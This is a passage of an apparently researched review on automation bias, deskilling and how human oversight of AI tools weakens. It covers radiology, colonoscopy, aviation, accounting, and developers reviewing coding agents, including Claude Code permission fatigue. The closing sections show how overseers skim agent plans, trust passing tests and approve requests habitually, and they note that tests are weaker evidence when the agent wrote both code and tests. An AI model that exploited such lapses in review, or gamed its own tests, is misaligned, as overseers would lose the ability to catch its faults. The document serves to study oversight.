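The mammography figures compare readers' scores with good and bad advice, but include no scores without advice. Part of each gap may therefore come from good advice raising the score, and the readers might have rated fewer than 80% correctly on their own. The aneurysm study includes an unaided comparison, but each of its percentages is based on only 30 readings.

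In both studies, more experienced readers were misled less by wrong AI suggestions, but even the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment rated fewer than half of the cases with wrong suggestions correctly. The difference between experience levels fits the idea that people who lose expertise defer more, but the experiments don't test this directly because they compare people at different career stages rather than following the same people over time.

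The advice in these experiments is also wrong more often than it usually is in practice. Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. But deployed tools can also perform poorly. The same review describes a sepsis warning system, used at hundreds of American hospitals, which an outside evaluation found to miss two-thirds of cases, while about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw its alerts one patient at a time could not have worked out these error rates.

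A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. According to Sánchez, their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with the AI, the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The sample is tiny, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test. But the same readers found most of these cancers when they worked alone, which is unusually clear evidence that they had the ability to find them and didn't use it when they had the AI.

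People defer to colleagues as well. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that in British double reading, the two readers agreed more often when the first was more experienced than the second, but it found no harm to the service's results. A hospital that replaces the second radiologist with an AI may therefore not be giving up two fully independent opinions.

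#### Training and "cognitive surrender"

Teaching people about the problem is an obvious remedy, and the AI Act relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. As Sánchez reports, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received the model's normal suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately.

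These doctors followed some of the bad advice despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether the training made them less likely to follow it.

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no reasoning of one's own. Mitchell and colleagues list it with "cognitive dependence" and "cognitive debt" when discussing skills that degrade with sustained use of AI. Researchers can observe surrender in an hour-long experiment, but they need repeated tests without AI to show that people's reasoning has got worse.

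### When good advice goes unused

Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned fifty doctors to work through difficult written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The trial took place in November and December 2023, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

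The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated effect was a gain of 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points above the doctors without it, though the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

The doctors may have failed to use good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first idea or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of these explanations. If these explanations are right, the doctors' problem was nearly the opposite of automation bias, and warning them to trust AI less would make it worse.

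On these cases, a hospital would have scored higher by using GPT-4's answers unchanged. That could also mean the doctors were unnecessary, but an overseer can be useful without outperforming the tool, and the scores don't show whether the doctors corrected any of the model's mistakes. The written cases also left out part of the job, since somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to record.

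The two readings imply different training for doctors. If doctors are failing to use good advice, they need practice in judging it, but if their contribution is unnecessary, practice in diagnosis matters mainly for outages and for cases the model gets wrong. To decide between the readings, a trial would have to separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong and count the doctors' changes in each group.

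This result is also early, and newer models have long since overtaken the one tested. Sánchez found no other randomised trial that compared doctors with and without a language model in open-ended diagnosis, but the search was selective, ran until August 2026 and excluded preprints. The trial of AI-trained doctors used a later model but compared good advice with bad.

Sánchez proposes that AI helped radiologists more than it helped these doctors because the radiologists could check its output more easily. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked, while a doctor checking a diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to produce it. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the two kinds of trial differ in many other ways, including the type of AI.

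### AI help with checking

If checking is the hard part, an AI could help with that too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on a task close to an overseer's. People judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The study used 1,918 such sentences, each with a reliable answer.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

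People were nevertheless better on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. The AI got 60.5% of these right and the majority vote got 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Giving these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The study then gave new groups of raters different amounts of help. Some saw everything the AI had produced, including its verdict. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 84% to 86%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though the screen warned them that the AI could be mistaken. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

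Raters in another group saw two full analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This debate format removed the over-reliance, but the raters did no better than unaided ones when the AI was right. They may have ignored both arguments.

The best version showed raters the search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be chance. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used a majority vote of raters who had this help. The raters still had to reach the verdict themselves, which is also the idea behind interfaces that make people judge before they see the AI's answer.

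This advantage did not last. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence now made them worse overall. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. But the study did not randomly assign how much practice people got, and better raters may also have been more likely to return. Either way, an organisation that tests a checking aid on beginners cannot assume it will still help them once they are good at the job.

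The division of labour also means that no rater would see the errors the AI makes when it is confident. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 125 of those were among the 1,638 it was confident about. Those 125 make up roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best combined system.

### Why people miss rare errors

Having people review those confident verdicts too might achieve little. Only about one in 13 was wrong, so a rater would see long runs of correct ones. Naito, drawing on earlier research, writes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors.

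One reason follows from signal detection theory and doesn't require any loss of ability or effort. If the benefits official wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, she should flag a claim only when it is more likely to be faulty than sound. When half of all claims are faulty, a slight suspicion is enough. When one in 100 is faulty, the evidence in the file has to favour a fault by more than 99 to 1 before she flags it.

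The table shows the result for an official whose sensitivity index, d′, is 2 throughout.

| Share of claims that are faulty | Faulty claims she flags | Sound claims she flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her detection rate falls from 84% to 10%, even though she can tell faulty claims from sound ones exactly as well as before. An examiner who looked only at the errors she missed would wrongly conclude she had lost her skill.

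She is making a mistake only if missing a faulty claim is worse than querying a sound one. If it is 99 times as bad, she should go back to the threshold in the first row even when only one claim in 100 is faulty. She would then catch 84% of the faulty claims but also query 16% of the sound ones, and managers who judge her by how many files she closes would soon ask her to stop.

Radiologists face the same choice on every shift, since a screening mammogram seldom shows a cancer. In the MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues showed readers the risk scores partly to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Knowing the scores would help readers raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But a low score also makes a cancer easier to dismiss. The trial's overall results suggest that the benefits outweighed this risk there. *Reader bias in breast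 cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when an AI sorts examinations by risk, the changed share of cancers in a radiologist's list may shift her threshold without her noticing.

People may also stop looking. In the eye-tracking study, readers spent less time on cancers that the AI had left unmarked, and a lower threshold for suspicion cannot help with something a reader has barely looked at. An official who demands too much evidence before querying a claim needs a different rule about when to query, while one who no longer opens the file needs a reason to open it. Planted errors may help with both problems because they make faults less rare, and they can also be a basis for paying people to stay vigilant.

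The experiments with wrong advice probably understate this problem. They planted errors in 30% to 50% of cases, and a good tool fails far less often, so overseers could miss a larger share of its errors than the participants did. Total harm may still fall because there are fewer errors to miss. In the table, an official who reviews 1,000 claims misses 54 of the 100 faulty ones when 10% are faulty. When 1% are faulty, she misses 9 of 10, so far fewer faulty claims get through, but her review catches only one.

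## Professionals observed working without the tool

The most direct evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, the camera examination of the bowel. Researchers in Poland and Norway measured how often doctors found growths when working without AI, before and after a period of using an AI detection aid. The doctors in Poland found growths less often afterwards, while those in Norway showed no clear change.

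### What the aid adds while it is on

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, cite a study of 136 specialists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer.

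*Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial* (Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial in which an aid raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Repici and colleagues report that doctors in both groups spent about seven minutes inspecting the bowel, so longer inspection does not explain the increase. Most of the extra adenomas were less than a centimetre across, according to Sánchez. The trial left out inexperienced endoscopists and those with low detection rates, as *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* notes.

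Across 44 trials described by Spadaccini and colleagues, computer aids raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly differed, at 0.16 per examination with an aid and 0.15 without. Some trials found little or no gain. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced endoscopists in Europe and Canada had a detection rate of 38.4% with the aid and 37.7% without it.

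The American health service for veterans tested an AI aid on a much larger scale, with more than 334,000 colonoscopies. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received the aid and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without it. The service has since decided to buy the aid for all its facilities. That seems reasonable on these figures, but the service will soon have no doctors working without the aid to serve as a comparison.

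### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a detection aid at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the aid was on some days and off others. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the aid arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the aid arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

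The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the aid arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the aid was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

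The doctors probably missed mostly small growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the number found could have changed by almost half in either direction without the study detecting it.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 24.7% to 20.2% at the other three combined, and the second difference could be due to chance. This does not cancel the result, because leaving out the centre with the largest drop always makes the average drop smaller. But a centre that starts with an unusually high rate is likely to fall back anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop.

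### Lost skill, lower effort or changed conditions

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause of the fall in detection, which Budzyń and colleagues call deskilling, because these doctors never stopped practising. The study includes 795 unaided examinations from the first period and 648 from the second, a fall of less than a fifth. That seems too small to explain why doctors with decades of experience would lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months.

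The researchers' own explanation is closer to lower effort. They suggest that people who rely on an aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while a detection aid was on. A doctor used to waiting for a marker to appear might keep scanning less thoroughly when the aid is off, even though he could still find the growths if he looked for them.

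In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation, skill reallocation. If the aid watches for growths, a doctor may put more attention into exposing the hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That would be sensible while the aid is in use but harmful on days without it. The Polish study did not record how long doctors spent on the inspection, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, so nobody can check whether they had begun to hurry.

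Conditions also changed during the study, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the aid. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, and the results with the aid make this explanation harder to dismiss. After the centres introduced the aid, doctors using it found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Across all examinations, with and without the aid, the rate fell from 28.4% to 24.0%, although the aid was meant to raise it. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain this fall. It could also have happened if the doctors had begun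 to look less carefully in all examinations and the aid made up for only part of the difference.

Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics barely changed the result, which is evidence against the explanation that the patients had changed. But the adjustment divided patients only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the records gave no reason for the examination for more than a third of them. A comparison group of doctors working at centres without the aid during the same months would have been much more informative, because if their detection rate had also fallen when screening stopped, the aid would be an unlikely cause of the decline.

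Budzyń and colleagues also question the large gains that some trials of detection aids have found. If using an aid makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, a trial that compares days with and without the aid will exaggerate the benefit. Zhou replies that we would first need to know whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using an aid at all. The veterans' study avoids the problem because it used separate facilities without the aid for comparison, and it still found a gain of about 4 points. So a decline in doctors' unaided performance cannot explain all of the benefit, though it may have inflated some of the larger estimates.

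In a published reply to their critics, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to find out whether the effect is real. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without a detection aid, then with one, then without it again. Together they carried out 5,013 colonoscopies. Six of the doctors were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

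The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and adenomas are one kind. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid, and all seven improved. When they then worked without it, the rate was 36.3%.

The adjusted odds ratio between these doctors' first and last periods was 1.03, which indicates no change. The group's rate makes it look as though they kept more than half of their gain, but the doctors with the lowest rates did very few examinations in the last period. Three of the seven did only 17, 25 and 14. If every doctor had gone back to their starting rate, the group's rate in the last period would have been 35.8%, almost exactly the actual figure.

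These doctors were also gaining general experience. Their examinations in the last period came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first. Newcomers working without the aid might have improved in that time, in which case an unchanged rate would conceal a failure to learn. There is some evidence against this. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, and they cite a study in which trainees' rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies.

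In a Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who had trained with an aid later did better in independent work than those who had trained without one. The study included only six endoscopists, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

The experienced Norwegians found a polyp of the required size in 28.3% of patients before they had the aid, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was gone. From the first period to the last, the rate rose for three of the six and fell for the others. The odds ratio between those two periods was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12).

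An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower a starting rate of 28.3% to about 23%. The trial's results are therefore compatible with a loss of about 5 percentage points, which would mean doctors missing growths they would once have found in about one patient in 20. They are also compatible with a small gain. This is much better evidence than a statement that there was no significant change, because it rules out a far larger loss.

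### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Their confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89, so if the studies had measured the same thing, a real fall of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points would be consistent with both results. The table gives the figures for experienced doctors.

| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
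|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| What counts as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided work after exposure | On days between days with the aid | After the aid had gone for good |
| Rate before the aid | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Rate with the aid | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Unaided rate after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio, unaided after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

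The Polish and Norwegian studies measured different things, however. The Norwegian measure counts only growths of at least 5 millimetres, which matter more to patients, so it could not have picked up a similar loss if the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas. It also depends on the doctor's own estimate of a polyp's size, whereas a laboratory has to confirm an adenoma.

Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, put most weight on timing. The Polish doctors were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors might look less carefully while they use the aid regularly and recover once they know it is not coming back. A loss that lasted only a few weeks would hardly show in an average over the whole final period.

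This is plausible, but alternating between aided and unaided work does not always lower unaided performance. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had the aid in half of its examination rooms for three years. The unaided detection rate did not decline. Doctors who had started with high rates got better at unaided work, and the rest showed no significant change. Over three years, however, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the aid.

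The amount of exposure to the tool does not explain the difference in any simple way. The Norwegian trial includes about 181 aided examinations per experienced doctor, while the Polish study includes about 39. The Polish figure leaves out the first weeks and some types of patient, so the true number was higher. Even so, if each aided examination slightly reduced a doctor's ability to detect, the Norwegian doctors should have declined more.

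The experienced doctors in the trial may have lost nothing because they had never relied on the aid. It did not raise their detection rate while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it and paid it little attention. Some found its sound signal disturbing. The trial may therefore be weak evidence about experienced doctors who do depend on an aid. The Polish doctors' detection rate was 3 points higher with the aid than without it in the same months, but that gap could be due to chance.

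The patients also differed, because the Norwegian study included people with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish study excluded. The share of patients who came for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0% between the experienced group's first and last periods. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so there was slightly less to find in the last period. The odds ratio of 0.93 is not adjusted for this, so the doctors' own performance may have held up a little better than the figure suggests.

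### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Three months with a detection aid is a short exposure compared with that of airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. They monitor it for most of a flight instead of flying the aircraft themselves.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots, including those who rarely practised, could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*).

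These are the abilities an overseer needs most. A benefits official has to keep track of where a case stands and what should happen next, even though her job requires no manual skill. The result also qualifies Bainbridge's account, in which the fine timing of manual control was among the first skills to deteriorate. Gan and Gan cite wider research on skill retention that agrees with the simulator study. It found that people who stop practising lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones.

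Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at one point in a career, so they could not show that the weaker skills had once been stronger. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The researchers say only that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots engage while supervising the automation.

Hand skills do seem to depend on practice when the task demands precision. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instrument readings. Gan and Gan report that the amount a pilot had flown recently predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues had found a similar link between recent flying and performance in simulator tests.

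This need not contradict the finding that hand skills last. A pilot can fly acceptably and still hold a course less precisely than a colleague who practised last week. So in an office, long service is a poor guide to present ability. An official with 20 years' experience who has not decided a claim alone since spring may do worse than a colleague with five years' experience who did so yesterday.

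The full title of *Flying the Needles* names flight deck automation as the cause, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of making fewer flights. Long-haul pilots use automation heavily, but they also make only a few flights a month, so they get few chances to land an aircraft however it is equipped. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend more training for these pilots or more frequent periods on short-haul routes, and either would help regardless of which cause matters more.

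Pilots may not notice their own decline. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. Because the study has no earlier scores for these pilots, it is clearer evidence of overconfidence than of lost skill.

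### Air France 447 and the accident record

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

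Other descriptions fit the crash better than deskilling, though people often cite it as an example. France's accident investigators noted in their 2012 final report that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, which is a failure to form a skill. The crew had also lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and its design made this worse. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the system treated it as invalid, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. That could have confused even a pilot with excellent hand-flying skills.

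One accident also can't be used to estimate how often automation causes or prevents crashes. Flights on which the autopilot kept a tired crew from making a mistake don't get the long reports that investigators write when people fail to take over.

Flying became far safer over the decades in which cockpit automation spread. In 2024, MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that there was one passenger death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training also improved over this period, so automation does not explain all of the gain. Still, whatever skill pilots lost did not cause enough deaths to reverse the trend.

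Lowy's *Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (Associated Press, 2011) reported that safety officials expected more deadly accidents from pilots who had lost their instincts for flying by hand. The falling death rate does not quite refute them, because pilots' unaided ability could have declined while the number of times they needed it declined faster.

In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared incident reports of poorly controlled landing approaches that pilots had been flying by hand, and found no significant difference between aircraft with traditional cockpits and aircraft with advanced ones. This evidence is not decisive, because pilots submit the reports voluntarily and a count of reports does not show how many approaches went well.

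Aviation is also an unusually favourable case, because its regulators require recent practice and airlines test pilots in simulators. An office that buys a claims program but neither requires practice nor tests its staff cannot assume that its record will look like the airlines'.

### Customer support during outages

Some workers have kept part of their gains when an AI tool stopped working. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during customer conversations. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled staff.

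The assistant sometimes went down, which let the researchers see how the same agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the company's best ones, which suggests they had learned from the assistant's advice rather than just passing it on.

An unplanned outage is a useful test because nobody has time to prepare for it and because it resembles the situation in which an organisation needs its fallback. But outages are not randomly assigned, so the problems customers bring during one may differ from those on other days. A short interruption also shows little about what agents would remember after a month, and the study covers only one kind of work at one firm. Tsipursky calls this part of the evidence suggestive.

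The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, by contrast, improved with their aid but returned to their starting level without it. The two tools give users different things to learn from. A suggested reply is a complete example of good work that an agent can read and reuse later. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where he should have looked, but not how to search the next patient's bowel.

Feedback may also matter. Tsipursky suggests that support agents learn because they revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacts and then handle another case, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. A doctor who misses a polyp usually hears nothing about it for years, if ever. The benefits official also gets little feedback on some of her mistakes. A family may appeal if she wrongly refuses its claim, but few people report being overpaid.

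## Case studies, interviews, usage records and surveys

Accountants at a firm in northern Europe regularly learned of their mistakes because the tax office contacted them whenever something in a report was wrong or unclear. After the firm adopted software that prepared the reports almost perfectly, the tax office nearly stopped contacting them. When the firm withdrew the software seven years later, its accountants struggled to do the work themselves.

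In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) reconstructed what happened from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. They had gone there in 2016 to study how accountants felt about automation in general, and learned of the lost skill by accident. Such cases are hard to find because few firms would volunteer that their experts can no longer do their jobs.

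### How an accounting firm lost a skill without noticing

The task was to keep accounts of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars, which lose value over time. In the firm's country, the loss of value that a company reports in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Accountants have to track the difference, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. The software, which the firm introduced in 2008, did all of this and produced a report laid out like the official tax form.

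The reports were correct, so no one could tell from them how little the accountants now had to understand. When the tax office asked a question, the software suggested an answer, and one accountant said she just copied and pasted it. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they began sending them without checking them.

The software could also show how it had calculated its figures. The accountants rarely looked, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the feature encouraged them to rely on the software, because they knew an explanation was available if they needed one.

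As a precaution, the firm made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses on the tax rules and teaching the others. It only encouraged the others to take courses, and it never tested anyone's skills. One accountant recalled that she often stopped listening during the internal training because the software already took care of the rules. Managers saw the same staff getting more done, and saw no problem that would justify spending money.

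In 2015 the firm moved everything to a single accounting system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the colleague with the training soon left, unhappy with the decision. The loss went unnoticed for some months, until clients and the tax office started asking about figures that did not match. Nobody had been entering the differences between the accounting and tax amounts. One accountant said they had not really known that the old software did this. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the reports.

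Staff then relearned the task from old client files, the software's manual, workshops and courses that were now compulsory. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal. That was far too slow to help with reports already due, so the firm's fallback was its former supplier.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as two loops that reinforce each other. In one loop, accountants who rely on the software pay less attention to the task and lose skill, which makes the task harder and the software more attractive. In the other, the firm sees good results and stops insisting on training. Unlike the tipping-point model, this account includes no estimated rates, so it can't be used to predict how quickly another firm's staff would lose skill.

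One of the accountants had 15 years at the firm and knew the task deeply, but afterwards felt unsure how to do it, which is deskilling. Two others had joined the department around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points, so they had mainly failed to form the skill rather than lost it.

The case shows that such a loss can happen and stay hidden for years, and it gives a believable account of how, but it does not show how common this is. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so estimates of the loss depend on the memories of people who already knew the outcome. They also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. Some of the errors might have followed any change of system in which nobody listed what the old one did. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues,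 2018) is an earlier account of the same firm discontinuing its fixed-asset software, so it is not a second example.

The software may still have been worth having, since seven years of faster and more accurate reports could well outweigh one very bad period. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. The firm could have kept most of the benefit if it had asked its accountants to prepare a few reports by hand before it switched the software off.

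### What developers accept as proof

The accountants described habits that had already caused trouble, but interviews can also uncover such habits earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised AI agents. Most were very experienced, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

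The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and broke large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. They did most of their checking at the end, when there was a large amount of code that they had not written, and they had developed several shortcuts for reviewing it.

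Several developers judged the agent's work by reading the plan they had agreed with it and assuming that the agent had followed it. Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are much quicker to read than code, and skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything that looked out of place.

The agent's users trusted it most on subjects they knew little about. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when their answers agreed.

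Some of these shortcuts are riskier than others. A plan records what the agent was going to do, so it is poor evidence of what the agent did. Passing tests are better evidence because the code has run, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. They are weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the code and the tests. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. The engineer would then need less skill at reading code and more at foreseeing how a program could fail. Agreement between two agents is weak evidence if both are likely to make the same mistake.

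Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible volume of work, but some developers did not use them. One read and approved every line because his coworkers relied on him to know exactly what the code did.

Developers also said they understood the agent's code only superficially. One spent quite a while working out where to make a very small change, such as to a font size. She was unfamiliar with that program, as any developer would be with a colleague's code, and had not necessarily become worse at programming. But an overseer needs both general skill and familiarity with the program to fix a fault quickly.

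Nobody examined the developers' work, so the interviews can't be used to determine how many faults they missed. The participants came mostly from well-funded technology firms and gave their agents small tasks that typically took a minute or less. A quick look at the result may be enough for a task that short but not for one that takes several hours.

### Approval requests and interruptions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that approving so many requests leads to approval fatigue. Users can escape this by turning off all the requests, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. Asking too often can therefore leave users less protected than asking occasionally.

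Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which the company takes as a sign that review can become habitual. The figure fits that explanation but does not establish it, since most requests are probably for harmless routine commands. An engineer who receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, would approve 97% if she refused all 20 and 10 harmless ones, or if she refused 30 harmless ones and approved every dangerous one. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which requests were dangerous and counting how many of them people approved.

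Anthropic cites the 97% figure to justify making auto mode, in which Claude works for longer without asking, the default on several of its plans. It says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If so, clicking through routine requests added little safety, and engineers lose little by giving it up. But Anthropic sells the product, so outside tests would be more convincing. It also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This figure measures output, and the users who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

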